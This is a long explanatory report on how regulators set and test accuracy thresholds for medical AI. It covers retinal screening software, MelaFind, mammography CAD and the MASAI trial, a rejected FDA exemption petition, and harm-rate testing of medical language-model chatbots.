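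The trial's statistical methods explain this. The researchers tested two hypotheses, that sensitivity was below 75% and that specificity was below 77.5%. The trial would succeed if they could reject both, each with at most a 2.5% risk of rejecting it wrongly. It succeeded, because the lower ends of the two intervals are well above those values. The published thresholds were the alternative hypotheses, which researchers use to work out how many patients they need. IDx's best estimate of sensitivity was above 85%, but the trial proved only that the true figure was above 75%.

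Among 198 diseased patients, the software had to detect 161 (81.3%) to reject the hypothesis that its sensitivity was 75%, and 179 (90.4%) to show a sensitivity above 85%. It detected 173. If the minimum acceptable sensitivity is 85%, a device that truly detects only 80% of cases should fail, but it would reach 161 detections and pass in about 35% of such trials.

The 85% floor was probably not a necessary condition in that sense. According to Abràmoff and colleagues, the alternative values reflected "anticipated enrollment numbers" as well as regulatory requirements, and the number of patients a company can recruit has no bearing on how many missed cases are too many. They also cite studies in which eye specialists who examined patients directly had average sensitivities of 33%, 34% and 73% against the same severity scale, so a device with 80% sensitivity might still find more disease than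 many examinations do.

The FDA had other reasons for authorising IDx-DR. The software flagged every patient at level 43 or above, so the cases of retinopathy it missed were mostly milder ones. Retinopathy also progresses slowly, and the agency reasoned that repeat screening would give doctors another chance to find it. These reasons are sensible, but they come from weighing benefits against risks rather than from the 85% figure.

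### Clear fail, clear pass or undecided

A device clearly fails a floor if the whole confidence interval for its accuracy lies below the floor, and clearly passes that one condition if the whole interval lies above it. Otherwise the result is undecided. With 95% intervals, a device whose true accuracy is exactly at the floor will clearly fail by chance in at most 2.5% of trials.

The number of diseased patients makes a large difference. For a floor of 85% sensitivity, exact binomial intervals give these boundaries:

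| Diseased patients | Clear fail | Undecided | Clear pass |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 77 or fewer detected | 78 to 92 | 93 or more |
| 1,000 | 827 or fewer detected | 828 to 872 | 873 or more |

A measured sensitivity of 80% is undecided in a trial with 100 diseased patients and a clear fail in one with 1,000. A device whose true sensitivity is 80% would clearly fail in about 26% of the smaller trials and 99% of the larger ones. If the authority lets undecided designs through, a company that expects a weak result therefore gains from running a small trial. If the authority refuses them, the company has a reason to recruit more patients.

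Measured against its published thresholds, IDx-DR clearly passed on specificity and was undecided on sensitivity.

A confidence interval accounts for chance in which patients enrolled, but not for patients who have no result. The Wisconsin readers had no completed grade for 40 participants, and Abràmoff and colleagues calculated the sensitivity in the unlikely case that the software was wrong about all of them. It would fall to 80.7%, with a published interval of 76.7% to 84.2%. That would be a clear fail against 85%, but the interval looks too narrow. An interval that narrow would require more than 400 diseased patients, about twice as many as the trial had. The ordinary calculation gives roughly 75% to 86%, which leaves the comparison with 85% undecided and has a lower end near the 75% that the trial was supposed to rule out.

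The software also rejected the photographs of 33 patients whom the readers had graded, and 10 of those patients were diseased. Sensitivity is 83% if those 10 count as missed and 88% if they count as found. The second figure is fairer if doctors follow the labelling, under which a patient without a result should be retested or referred immediately.

A confidence interval also doesn't account for disagreement about who has the disease. The review *The Role of Artificial Intelligence in the Diagnosis and Management* describes a Dutch study of IDx-DR in patients with type 2 diabetes. The software's sensitivity was 91% when specialists graded the images under one European scheme, but 68% under an international scheme. It was therefore above an 85% floor or far below it, depending on the definition of disease. A floor needs to specify the reference standard, or a company could meet it by choosing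 the standard that gives higher sensitivity.

### MelaFind's two targets

MelaFind consisted of a hand-held imager and a computer. The imager photographed a mole in ten bands of light, from blue to near infrared, and the software classified the mole as positive or negative according to how disorganised its structure was. A dermatologist who was unsure whether to biopsy the mole could use the result as extra information.

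The company, later named MELA Sciences, ran its main trial at seven sites in 2007 and 2008. Dermatologists enrolled 1,831 pigmented lesions and biopsied all of them so that pathologists could establish which were melanomas. BioWorld reported that, according to the company, it had made a binding agreement with the FDA on the sensitivity and specificity endpoints before the trial. The company had to show, with 95% confidence, that MelaFind detected at least 95% of melanomas. The device's specificity only had to be better than that of the dermatologists in the trial.

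The FDA's *Summary of Safety and Effectiveness Data* (2011) reports that MelaFind flagged 112 of 114 melanomas, or about 98%, excluding lesions that dermatologists had already called definite melanomas. Its specificity was 10.6%, compared with 5.5% for the dermatologists.

The specificity result was secure, since the interval for the difference ran from 3.3 to 7.7 percentage points. The sensitivity result depended on the choice of method. The company calculated a lower limit of 95.1% using the mid-P method with a 5% risk of error. The FDA used another method and got 95.0% with the same risk of error, but 94.1% with the 2.5% risk that IDx later used. The agency accepted that the company had met its target, but the result is undecided by the rule above because the 95% interval runs from 94.1% to 99.7%.

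MelaFind passed narrowly, missing two of 114 melanomas. A device with a true sensitivity of exactly 95% would miss two or fewer about 7% of the time. The mid-P method counts only half the probability of the exact result observed, which lowers the figure to 4.6%, just under the 5% limit. With one more missed melanoma, the mid-P figure would have been 12%.

### A device that flags almost everything

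A device that calls every mole suspicious has a sensitivity of 100%. It passes any sensitivity floor, and a larger trial will only make the pass more convincing. (A specificity floor on its own has the opposite defect, because a device that never flags anything will pass it.)

Suppose a device flags a share q of all moles at random. It will flag the same share of the melanomas, so its sensitivity is q and its specificity is 1 − q. The two add up to 100% whatever q is. Any excess over 100%, called Youden's index, therefore measures how much better a device is than random flagging.

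| | Sensitivity | Specificity | Excess over 100% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagging everything | 100% | 0% | 0 |
| MelaFind, main trial | 98.3% | 10.8% | 9 points |
| MelaFind, reader study | 97% | 9% | 6 points |
| Dermatologists, reader study | 72% | 51% | 23 points |
| IDx-DR | 87.2% | 90.7% | 78 points |

The main-trial figures in this table count other high-grade lesions along with melanomas. Comparing MelaFind with IDx-DR is rather unfair, because every mole in the MelaFind trial already looked suspicious enough for a biopsy, while most of the patients IDx enrolled were healthy. MelaFind did better than chance. Only 3 of the 160 moles it called negative (1.9%) were serious, compared with 10.7% of all the moles it could read. But it called 90% of the moles it could read positive, so a dermatologist would rarely get a negative result, which was the informative one.

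MelaFind would have clearly failed an absolute specificity floor of 20%, since the upper limit of the FDA's confidence interval for its specificity was 13.2%. The agreed condition instead compared the device with the trial's own dermatologists, which was too easy to meet. The dermatologists had picked the trial's moles for biopsy, so their specificity on those moles was bound to be close to zero.

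In the reader study, 110 dermatologists who had not taken part in the trial decided from photographs and case histories whether they would biopsy 130 of its moles. On average they would have missed 28% of the melanomas, compared with 3% for MelaFind. They would have spared about half of the harmless moles from biopsy, compared with 9% for MelaFind. In the main trial, about 78 moles in 1,000 were melanomas. At that rate, following MelaFind instead of these dermatologists would find about 20 more melanomas per 1,000 moles, but would also lead to roughly 380 more biopsies of moles that were not melanomas.

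That trade-off could be worthwhile, since a biopsy is a small procedure and a missed melanoma can kill. Youden's index doesn't account for this difference in harm because it gives both kinds of error the same weight. However, doctors can make the same trade-off without a machine. Four of the dermatologists matched MelaFind almost exactly just by being very willing to biopsy. Each had a sensitivity of at least 95%, and together they averaged 97% sensitivity and 10% specificity.

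### A refusal that people could reasonably dispute

The FDA sent the company a not-approvable letter in 2010, and the company challenged it. The agency didn't mention the letter in its 2011 summary, but it did record the objections an advisory panel raised in November 2010.

The company had a strong procedural case because its trial had met endpoints that, it said, the FDA had agreed to in a binding document. An agency that adds a condition after seeing the results takes away much of the value of setting one in advance. The company could also cite the reader study, in which dermatologists had missed more than a quarter of the melanomas. Nearly all the invasive melanomas in the trial were less than a millimetre thick, and surgeons can usually cure those by removing them.

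Critics of the device questioned whether the agreed endpoints measured anything useful. Dermatologists had already chosen every mole in the trial for biopsy, so MelaFind could not find a melanoma that they would have left alone. In that group it could help only by sparing patients a biopsy. Its negative results would have spared 157 harmless moles but left 3 serious lesions in place. Panel members worried that a negative result might persuade a doctor not to biopsy a suspicious mole. Only dermatologists had used the device in the trial, and panel members also worried that doctors without dermatology training would use it.

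MelaFind also gave no reading for 155 of the 1,794 eligible moles. Of those, 29 (18.7%) were melanomas or other high-grade lesions, a higher share than among the moles it called positive (11.7%). If those 29 count as missed, its sensitivity to serious lesions falls from 98% to 84%, well below the 95% floor. Doctors can avoid missing them by biopsying every mole the device can't read, but then it gives them even less help in avoiding biopsies.

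The panel voted 10 to 6 that MelaFind was safe, 8 to 6 that it was effective, and 8 to 7, with one abstention, that its benefits outweighed its risks. The company then narrowed its claims. Only dermatologists who had completed a training programme could use the device. They were not to use it to confirm a diagnosis of melanoma, and they had to look again at any mole it couldn't analyse. The FDA approved it on 1 November 2011.

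The main trial had ended in July 2008, so the FDA based its approval on the same trial data as its refusal, but for a narrower use. Restricting the claim in this way is the second of Goodenough's three responses to contrary evidence. New labelling would not have overcome a clear failure on accuracy. MelaFind had met its specificity target, and its sensitivity result was, at worst, inconclusive. The remaining objections concerned how doctors would behave and how many needless biopsies are acceptable to find one melanoma. Both the 2010 refusal and the later approval were defensible. The case for refusing would have been far stronger if the FDA had set an absolute specificity floor in 2006.

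The agency required the company to study, after approval, whether dermatologists found more melanomas with MelaFind than without it, and whether their false alarms rose substantially. Syfrah, a website that copies trial records, lists the study as terminated, with a start date of November 2012. MelaFind is no longer on sale, according to DermaSensor (2026), which makes a competing device. That alone doesn't show that MelaFind was unsafe, since a product can also disappear because too few doctors buy it.

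Some devices still have low specificity. DermaSensor reports a sensitivity of 95.5% for its device, against a goal of 90%, and a specificity of 20.7%. The device therefore flagged cancers 16 percentage points more often than benign lesions, whereas random flagging would flag both equally often. The trial again included only moles and other lesions that doctors had biopsied, but these were primary care doctors, who judged 83% of the cancers correctly without the device.

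### What the FDA asks for now

When the FDA authorised IDx-DR, it wrote rules for later retinal software of the same type. Companies must report sensitivity, specificity and the predictive values (how often a positive or a negative answer is right), each with a confidence interval, but the rules set no minimum for any of them. The 85% threshold applied to one trial, so a competitor that scored 80% wouldn't automatically fail, although reviewers would compare it with IDx-DR or another predicate.

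For skin-lesion devices, the agency discussed accuracy floors with a new advisory panel in July 2022. Panel members advised that the floors should depend on the type of lesion and on who uses the device, and should be higher for a device that works alone than for one that assists a doctor. They also wanted two requirements that MelaFind's targets had lacked: the floors should account for false positives, and companies should show that a device improves doctors' performance or patients' outcomes.

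The FDA's *General and Plastic Surgery Devices; Reclassification of Optical Diagnostic Devices* (2026) moved MelaFind's type of device from class III to class II, so new ones can now go through a 510(k). Most of the panel had thought there was too little information for this. The FDA disagreed but added requirements, including tests on patients of different ages and skin types. Only 9 of the 1,831 moles in MelaFind's trial came from patients with the two darkest skin types. Companies must also collect data after the device goes on sale, unless the FDA decides the earlier evidence makes this unnecessary.

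The FDA's general guidance on AI devices was still listed as a draft, "not for implementation", in July 2026. *Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Device Software Functions* (2025), issued that January, covers what a company should submit about its data, its model, how it validated the device's performance and how it plans to monitor the device in use. The FDA recommends evidence on whether a device benefits patients of different races, ethnicities, sexes and ages similarly. Soon after the draft was issued, the law firm Greenberg Traurig warned in *FDA Releases Draft Guidance on AI-Enabled Medical Devices* that the new administration might revise it. The FDA did finalise a narrower guidance in August 2025, *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025), which deals with changes to an AI device that its maker plans in advance.

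The 2025 draft would remain a set of recommendations even if finalized, and the FDA notes that it doesn't cover all the data needed to support a particular use. A company still has to ask the agency what sensitivity its own software must reach, against which reference standard and with how much certainty. The FDA encourages companies to ask early, particularly when they plan to validate a device by a new method.

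## Mammography software that was approved and did not help

A trial can show that software finds disease without showing that it helps patients. Doctors have to act on what the software finds, and they may respond differently in a busy clinic than in a trial. The best-documented example is computer-aided detection (CAD) for mammograms, the X-rays used to screen women for breast cancer. The disappointing products date from the 1990s and 2000s, and newer software has done much better in a large trial.

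### What the FDA approved in 1998

R2 Technology, a Californian company, took its M1000 ImageChecker through premarket approval, the route that doesn't rely on a predicate. The FDA received the application in December 1997 and approved it on 26 June 1998, according to the agency's *Premarket Approval (PMA)* entry for the device.

A radiologist first read the mammogram in the usual way, then switched on ImageChecker. The machine scanned the film with a laser, searched the digital image for signs of cancer and marked suspicious areas on a monitor. The radiologist looked at those areas again on the original film and decided whether any needed further tests.

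In its announcement, the FDA (1998) estimated that radiologists missed 20 cancers for every 80 they found through screening. About half of the missed cancers had visible signs that the radiologist had overlooked, and the other half looked benign. In R2's studies of more than 40,000 mammograms, ImageChecker raised detection from about 80 cancers in 100 to almost 88, an increase that would account for most of the overlooked cancers. The agency's outside advisers unanimously endorsed the device, according to The Gray Sheet's *R2's ImageChecker CAD Unanimously Endorsed By Radiology Panel*.

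Marking cancers that radiologists overlook is a sensible necessary condition for computer-aided detection (CAD) software, which would be useless otherwise. But women benefit only if radiologists can also tell the right marks from all the false ones, and don't read less carefully because the software will check their work.

### CAD in ordinary clinics

Joshua Fenton of the University of California, Davis, led the first large study of CAD in community practice, summarised in NIH's *Computer-Aided Detection Reduces the Accuracy of Mammograms* (2007). His team followed 222,135 women at 43 facilities in Colorado, New Hampshire and Washington from 1998 to 2002. Seven of the facilities began using CAD during that time, all with ImageChecker.

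*Diagnostic Accuracy of Digital Screening Mammography With and Without Computer-Aided Detection* (Lehman, Wellman and colleagues, 2015) covers a later period, when clinics were replacing film with digital images. It compares 495,818 mammograms read with CAD and 129,807 read without it between 2003 and 2009. The study included 323,973 women, 271 radiologists and 66 facilities.

| | Seven facilities before CAD, 1998–2002 | Same facilities with CAD | Without CAD, 2003–2009 | With CAD, 2003–2009 |
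|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity | 80.4% | 84.0% | 87.3% | 85.3% |
| Specificity | 90.2% | 87.2% | 91.4% | 91.6% |
| Women recalled for more tests, per 100 mammograms | 10.1 | 13.2 | 9.1 | 8.7 |
| Cancers found per 1,000 mammograms | 4.15 | 4.20 | 4.10 | 4.06 |
| Biopsies per 1,000 mammograms | 14.7 | 17.6 | not reported | not reported |

(The 1998–2002 figures are raw, while those for 2003–2009 come from a statistical model.)

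Fenton's seven facilities recalled nearly a third more women after they adopted CAD and did 20% more biopsies, yet they found almost the same number of cancers per 1,000 mammograms. The increases in recalls and biopsies are far too large to be due to chance. The effect on sensitivity is less clear, because only 156 women whose mammograms were read with CAD had cancer. The 95% interval for sensitivity with CAD ran from 77% to 89%, which includes both the 80% measured before CAD and the 88% from R2's studies.

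Fenton's team estimated that for every additional woman whose cancer CAD revealed, 156 women had a false recall and 14 had an unnecessary biopsy. This estimate seems to assume that the whole measured rise in sensitivity was real. About 5.5 women per 1,000 had cancer, so a 3.6 percentage point rise in sensitivity would find 0.2 more cancers per 1,000 mammograms, with 31 more recalls. If the rise was partly due to chance, there were more false recalls and unnecessary biopsies for each extra cancer found.

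Lehman and colleagues had 2,520 cancers in their CAD group, enough to estimate the effect of CAD on sensitivity fairly precisely. A rough calculation from their two confidence intervals puts that effect between a loss of 5 percentage points and a gain of 1. The gain of almost 8 points that the FDA reported in 1998 lies well outside that range. Excluding each radiologist's first year with CAD did not change the result, so inexperience with the software doesn't explain it.

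Neither study assigned CAD at random. Other changes at Fenton's seven facilities could have raised recall rates, although the patients and radiologists there stayed much the same. In the later study, radiologists may have used CAD more often on difficult images. Lehman and colleagues partly addressed differences between radiologists by examining 107 who read mammograms both with and without CAD. Their sensitivity was 83.3% with CAD and 89.6% without it. This hardly suggests a hidden benefit, although the paper urges caution because the result comes from a subgroup.

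Some evidence did favour CAD. AuntMinnie's *Study finds that CAD improves mammography's sensitivity* describes a 2008 study by Matthew Gromet in which a single reader with CAD found a larger share of cancers with only a small increase in recalls. *Single reading with computer-aided detection for screening mammography* (2008), a British trial in about 31,000 women, compared one reader using CAD with two readers working without it. Both methods found almost the same number of cancers. Two readers normally find more cancers than one does, so CAD may have helped in that trial, and perhaps a clinic short of radiologists could have made good use of it, but American clinics as a whole didn't get that benefit.

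### Why finding overlooked cancers wasn't enough

A radiologist had to consider about 2,000 false marks for each real cancer that the software marked. If CAD found one extra cancer in every 1,000 women, which Lehman and colleagues regard as the most optimistic view, a radiologist would have to act on one correct mark and dismiss between 2,000 and 4,000 others. Acting on too many marks leads to needless biopsies, and a radiologist who gets used to dismissing them may dismiss the correct one too.

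This might explain why recalls rose in the first study and not in the second. Radiologists may have taken the marks seriously at first and later learned to ignore them, although the software and the images also changed between the two periods. Radiologists can also trust CAD too much. Lehman and colleagues cite an earlier experiment in which radiologists were less likely to call certain visible lesions abnormal if the software hadn't marked them.

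CAD spread quickly despite this. In 2001, radiologists in the United States used it for less than 5% of screening mammograms. Medicare, the public insurer for older Americans, increased its payment for CAD in 2002, and by 2008 radiologists used it for 74% of Medicare patients' screening mammograms. Lehman and colleagues put the cost at more than $400 million a year. Some readers may have taken this wide use as evidence that CAD worked rather than that insurers paid for it.

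ImageChecker looks like a false pass if an acceptable device must improve screening in ordinary clinics. But the FDA could hardly have known this in 1998. Fenton's team calculated that measuring CAD's effect on sensitivity in community practice would take about 750,000 mammograms, many times more than R2 had studied. Requiring that much evidence before approval would have kept both good and bad products off the market. A more practical safeguard is to approve such a device on condition that the maker studies it in use, as the FDA later did with MelaFind, and to make payment depend on the result.

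### A Swedish trial of newer software

The strongest evidence for current mammography AI comes from the Mammography Screening with Artificial Intelligence trial (MASAI) in Sweden. In 2021 and 2022, researchers randomly assigned about 106,000 women to two groups. In the control group, two radiologists normally read each mammogram, as is standard in much of Europe. In the other group, a program called Transpara first gave each mammogram a risk score. One radiologist then read those with low scores and two read those with high scores, with the program's marks to help them.

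Hernström and colleagues published the full results on cancer detection and workload in *The Lancet Digital Health* in 2025. Gommers and colleagues published the results on interval cancers in *The Lancet* in 2026. Interval cancers are cancers diagnosed between a clear screening result and the next screening.

| | With AI | Standard double reading |
|---|---|---|
| Women | 53,043 | 52,872 |
| Cancers found at screening | 338 | 262 |
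| Interval cancers | 82 | 93 |
| Sensitivity | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Specificity | 98.5% | 98.5% |
| Readings by radiologists | 61,248 | 109,692 |

Radiologists in the AI group found 29% more cancers per 1,000 women with 44% fewer readings, and specificity was the same in both groups. These results address the main complaint about older CAD, that it produced more alarms but helped find hardly any more cancers.

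R2's studies tested whether software could point out cancers that radiologists had missed. MASAI tested the whole screening process, including what radiologists did with the AI's advice. It assigned women randomly, so differences between them are unlikely to explain the result, and it followed them afterwards. Finding more cancers at screening isn't clearly good in itself, since some grow slowly and might never have caused harm. With older CAD, the extra cancers tended to be in situ, meaning they hadn't spread into surrounding tissue and were generally less dangerous. In MASAI, 53 of the 76 extra cancers were invasive.

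If those 76 extra cancers would otherwise have caused symptoms within two years, interval cancers should have fallen by a similar number, but they fell by only 11. Most of the other 65 would probably have been found at a later screening, though finding them earlier may still help, and some might never have caused harm. The ratio of interval cancer rates was 0.88, with a 95% interval from 0.65 to 1.18. The researchers had set out to show that AI would not raise the rate by more than 20%. The result narrowly met that condition, but it doesn't settle whether AI lowers the rate, because the interval includes both a fall and a rise of up to 18%.

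MASAI tested one program in one country's screening service and didn't measure deaths from breast cancer. It also compared AI with two readers, while most American clinics use one. An American hospital that buys a different program would have to assume that its own radiologists would get the same benefit, much as buyers of ImageChecker did.

### What recalls can and can't reveal

Trials like MASAI are rare, so researchers also look for false passes in recall records. *Early Recalls and Clinical Validation Gaps in Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices*, published in *JAMA Health Forum* in 2025, examined 950 AI devices that the FDA had authorised by late 2024. Makers had recalled 60 of them (6.3%), in 182 recalls. About 43% of the recalls came within a year of authorisation. Most of the recalled devices had no reported clinical validation (testing on patient data).

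This is a reason to ask for more clinical testing, but 6.3% isn't an estimate of the share of bad devices the FDA allowed onto the market. A recall in the United States doesn't always remove a product from the market. It may be a software update that fixes one fault while hospitals keep using the device, so some of the 60 may be good devices with a fault that the maker has since corrected. The recalled devices averaged about three recalls each, so a few products with many small corrections could account for much of the total number of recalls.

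Recalls miss bad devices too. Someone has to notice a fault, trace it to the device and report it, which is more likely for a product in wide use. Recall data would have shown almost none of the harm from older CAD, because the software worked as its maker had designed it. Neither a woman who had a needless biopsy nor her radiologist could tell that CAD was the cause. Fenton found the pattern only by comparing more than 400,000 mammograms.

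The share of early recalls is also hard to interpret because the FDA has authorised many AI devices in recent years, and a device on sale for only 11 months can't yet have been recalled in its second year. Some clustering in the first year would therefore appear even if the risk of a recall never changed. A fairer comparison would follow devices with and without clinical validation for the same length of time and account for how many patients each one served.

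### Harrison.ai's proposal to skip later reviews

In October 2025, the consultancy Rubrum Advising petitioned the FDA on behalf of the Australian company Harrison.ai to rely more on monitoring devices after sale and less on reviewing them before sale (Discoveries in Health Policy, 2025). US law lets the FDA exempt a type of class II device from 510(k) premarket notification if other controls can reasonably assure its safety and effectiveness.

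Carey's *Petition to U.S. FDA proposes alternative pathway for radiology AI* describes a petition that would let a maker with a 510(k) clearance for radiology AI add new capabilities by following post-market study requirements instead of filing a new 510(k). The petition covered four types of software that detect or diagnose disease in medical images or alert doctors to urgent cases. One type was the medical image analyzer, the category in which the FDA now lists ImageChecker.

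Harrison.ai argued that current rules were "burdensome and ill-suited to the rapidly evolving nature of AI", as quoted in Radiology Business' *Radiology artificial intelligence firm asks FDA to exempt certain devices*. In *Closing the AI innovation gap*, the company says it wanted to give doctors more comprehensive diagnostic support, never to reduce safeguards. It argues that American patients suffer from the gap between the tools available to them and those available elsewhere. A 510(k) decision does take months on average, and no count of device failures includes the patients whose disease goes unnoticed in the meantime.

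In its press release, *Harrison.ai submits FDA petition to increase US access to innovative radiology AI*, the company also offered active monitoring after sale, transparency and mandatory training for qualified users as conditions. The FDA's existing special controls would still apply, and the agency could still inspect makers and oversee recalls.

The FDA refused the petition on 1 April 2026. In its decision letter, quoted in Carey's *FDA strikes down radiology AI 510(k) exemption arguments*, the agency wrote that holding a 510(k) clearance "may not reflect that a manufacturer is proficient" in the processes used to develop the cleared device. It doubted even more that one clearance showed proficiency in the processes that future devices would need. The agency also cited variable performance, the risk of false results and the limits of monitoring after sale, according to Becker's Hospital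 Review's *FDA denies exemption request for radiology AI devices*.

An invented example supports the FDA's main reason. Suppose half of all makers are strong and half are weak, and 90% of the strong makers' devices are acceptable but only 50% of the weak makers' are. As in the first section's example, 98% of acceptable devices and 60% of unacceptable ones pass review. A strong maker's device then passes 94% of the time and a weak maker's 79%, so a maker with one clearance has a 54% chance of being strong. The chance that its next device is acceptable is 0.54 × 0.90 + 0.46 × 0.50, or about 72%, up from 70% before the clearance.

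Better reviews would make little difference. If only 5% of unacceptable devices passed, one clearance would raise the chance to 75%, because weak makers also produce some acceptable devices. Five consecutive clearances under the original, weaker review would raise it to 78%. A single clearance is therefore almost useless for predicting the quality of the next product, though a longer track record helps somewhat.

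The refusal still depends on the assumption that reviewing the next device is useful. Harrison.ai could point out that the FDA's radiology office very rarely refuses a 510(k), and that ImageChecker passed a stricter review than the 510(k). Review may still be useful despite the low refusal rate, because makers test their devices more thoroughly when they expect a review, and reviewers often ask for more data before they decide. But nobody outside the agency can measure how many bad devices this keeps off the market.

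The history of CAD also weakens the case for replacing premarket evidence with monitoring. Nine years passed between ImageChecker's approval and Fenton's results, and his team needed cancer registries to find out which women had the disease. A maker that only collected complaints, or checked whether its software still marked the same images, would have found nothing wrong. Monitoring could replace some premarket evidence if makers had to compare outcomes with and without their software and stop selling products that didn't help.

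Radiologists were wary of relying on manufacturers to follow the rules. Members of the American College of Radiology (ACR) who were asked about the petition expected most manufacturers to comply in good faith, but wanted patient safety to remain the FDA's highest priority. Harrison.ai says the 48 public comments varied widely but broadly agreed that the gap between the US and other countries was real. Agreement that patients are waiting too long gives the FDA a reason to look for a faster way to check safety, but it doesn't establish whether the next device is safe.

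The FDA suggested that makers use predetermined change control plans instead. A maker describes in its application how it intends to change a device and how it will test each change. If the FDA authorises the plan, those changes don't need a new 510(k). This could spare Harrison.ai some repeat reviews when it updates a cleared product, but a new product for a different disease would still need its own review.

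## Medical software built on language models, where every system sometimes fails

Mammography software marks spots on an image, so researchers can count how many of the marks were right. A large language model, the kind of AI behind ChatGPT, writes free text. It accepts almost any question and may answer the same question differently each time, so testers can't list the possible answers in advance, and one good answer doesn't guarantee that the next will be good.

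Every known medical chatbot sometimes gives dangerous advice, so a rule that it must never do so can't separate good designs from bad ones. An authority that enforced this rule would ban the whole technology, and would have to argue that patients are safer without any of these products. A more useful necessary condition is that the software gives dangerous advice in fewer than x% of cases. To apply it, the authority has to define the population of cases, find graders who agree about what is dangerous, and choose a tolerable x.

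### Two harmful answers in 200 conversations

Suppose testers hold 200 conversations with a chatbot, chosen at random to match real use, and graders find a harmful answer in two of them. The estimated rate is 1%, but the true rate could be much lower or higher. The table gives exact binomial intervals for this result and two others.

| Conversations with a harmful answer | Estimated rate | 95% interval | The same interval, per million conversations |
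|---|---|---|---|
| 0 of 200 | 0% | 0% to 1.8% | 0 to 18,000 |
| 2 of 200 | 1% | 0.12% to 3.6% | 1,200 to 36,000 |
| 20 of 2,000 | 1% | 0.6% to 1.5% | 6,000 to 15,000 |

In a million conversations, a 1% rate of harmful answers means 10,000 of them. Fewer people will be hurt, because many will ignore the advice or check it with a doctor. If one in 20 harmful answers leads to an injury (an invented figure), the chatbot injures about 500 people, though the test results are consistent with 60 to 1,800 injuries.

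Now suppose the ceiling on harmful answers is 1%. Under the same interval rule as for the accuracy floors, two harmful answers in 200 conversations leave the result undecided, and six or more are a clear fail. A clear pass is impossible with so few conversations, because even with no harmful answers in 200, the true rate could still be as high as 1.8%. To pass, the maker would need at least 368 conversations with no harmful answers.

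Testing a chatbot on more conversations won't help if they don't resemble the ones it will have with patients and their families. It may do well on tidy questions written by doctors and badly on those of a frightened parent who leaves out the child's age. The tolerable injury rate also depends on the alternative. Five hundred injuries per million conversations might be acceptable if the same people would otherwise have had no advice and come to more harm, but not if they would have seen a doctor.

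### NOHARM, a test with defined cases and graders

Wu, Nateghi Haredasht and colleagues (2025), in *First, do NOHARM*, provide much of what such a condition needs. They took 100 written questions that primary care doctors at Stanford had sent to specialists and rebuilt them so that nobody could identify the patients. The cases cover ten specialties, from allergy to lung disease. For each case, specialists also chose ten changes of detail that should not affect the advice, so the cases and their variants make 1,100 test items.

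The researchers then compiled 4,249 actions that a doctor might take in these cases, such as ordering a blood test or starting a drug. Three doctors rated each action from 1 to 9 on whether its benefits outweigh its harms. Recommending an action rated 1 to 3 is an error of commission, and leaving out one rated 7 to 9 is an error of omission. An error counts as severe only if all three doctors gave the action the most extreme rating.

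In one case, a 68-year-old woman with advanced melanoma had a dangerous reaction to an infusion of the cancer drug nivolumab. She wanted to continue, and her next dose was due in two weeks. GPT-5.5 recommended cancelling that dose and referring her urgently to an allergy specialist. Gemini 2.5 Pro, an older model, recommended going ahead with a slower infusion and drugs to dampen the reaction.

Wu and colleagues first published the study in December 2025. Their revised version reports automated tests from May and June 2026 that include newer models. Across 20 language models and four clinical tools that look up medical sources before answering, the share of cases with potential for severe harm ranged from 2.9% to 24.6%. The clinical tools had the lowest rates. Giving no advice would have had potential for severe harm in 37% of cases.

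More than 80% of the severe errors were omissions. A condition that counted only bad recommendations would miss most of these errors, and a chatbot could meet it by recommending nothing. MelaFind had the opposite defect, since it flagged almost everything.

These rates are less precise than 1,100 items would suggest, because different versions of one case tended to go right or wrong together. The correlation between versions, ρ, was between 0.5 and 0.85, where 0 would mean that versions of one case are no more alike than separate cases. With 11 versions of each case, the standard correction is

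effective number of cases = 1,100 / (1 + 10ρ)

which gives between 116 and 183. On a rough calculation, the interval around the best system's 2.9% then runs from about 1% to 7% or 8%, while the worst system's rate is almost certainly above 15%. Against a ceiling of 10%, the best system would clearly pass and the worst would clearly fail.

A 10% ceiling would be arbitrary. An authority that chose it because some systems pass and others fail would be ranking products, but a necessary condition has to be based on how much harm is acceptable. Requiring only that a system be better than doing nothing would be too lenient. Every system met that standard, and a patient's real alternative is usually a doctor.

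The rates also depend on how answers were graded. Language models graded each answer by matching it to the doctors' list of actions. They agreed with doctors at 0.80 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, about as well as the doctors agreed with one another (0.78). Graders agree much less when they have to score harm without such a list. *No-Harm-Jury* (2026), which proposes a panel of models as graders, cites a study by Nasser in which models' absolute scores agreed at only about 0.04 on a similar scale. When graders agree that little, a chatbot could pass or fail depending on which model grades it.

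Agreement doesn't make a standard right, though. Wu and colleagues acknowledge that their grader was very strict and often counted an action as omitted if the answer only implied it. That raises the measured rates, while requiring all three doctors to agree lowers them. They therefore warn against treating the rates as how often real injuries occur. Most of the cases are also puzzling but not urgent, so they reveal little about emergencies or routine visits.

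*No-Harm-Jury* also cites a study in which doctors judged 5% to 13% of chatbot answers to real patients' questions unsafe. That range overlaps with NOHARM's, but the questions, graders and definition of harm differed, so nobody could apply one ceiling to both.

NOHARM also included a randomised study of 101 doctors, who each wrote plans for six cases. The doctors scored higher with access to GPT-5.4 than with only conventional resources. Even with GPT-5.4, they scored below the best models alone, partly because they left out good recommendations from GPT-5.4. As with the older mammography software, testing the software alone doesn't show how doctors will use its advice. The study scored written plans and didn't measure patients' health.

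### When one failure is enough

A 1% failure rate can arise in two ways. One chatbot might give a harmful answer to any question once in 100 tries. Another might answer 99% of questions safely every time and always fail on the remaining 1%. Testers can tell the two apart by repeating a question that got a harmful answer, but not by asking each question only once.

OpenAI released the HealthBench benchmark in 2025. According to *Reasoning LLMs in the Medical Domain* (2025), it contains 5,000 health conversations, with scoring criteria that OpenAI developed with 262 doctors from 60 countries. To measure reliability, OpenAI generated several answers to the same conversation and kept the worst score. A model that always gave equally good answers would show no drop from its average score, but worst-case performance was about a third lower than average. These scores are for models from 2025, not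 current ones, but the method still applies.

The number of attempts must be set in advance. If each answer has an independent 1% chance of being harmful, the chance of at least one harmful answer is about 10% in ten attempts and about 63% in 100. With enough attempts, requiring no harmful answers is effectively the same as requiring that the system never give one, and every system fails.

*Clinician input steers AI toward accurate and harmful recommendations* (2026) tested whether 21 models would repeat harmful next steps included in a clinician's reasoning. The researchers also tried keeping only the steps that appeared in most of a model's repeated answers, which reduced harmful advice on average. This would have removed all potentially fatal advice from ten of the models. Each of the other 11 repeated at least one potentially fatal step in most of its answers, so a majority vote would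 have kept that step.

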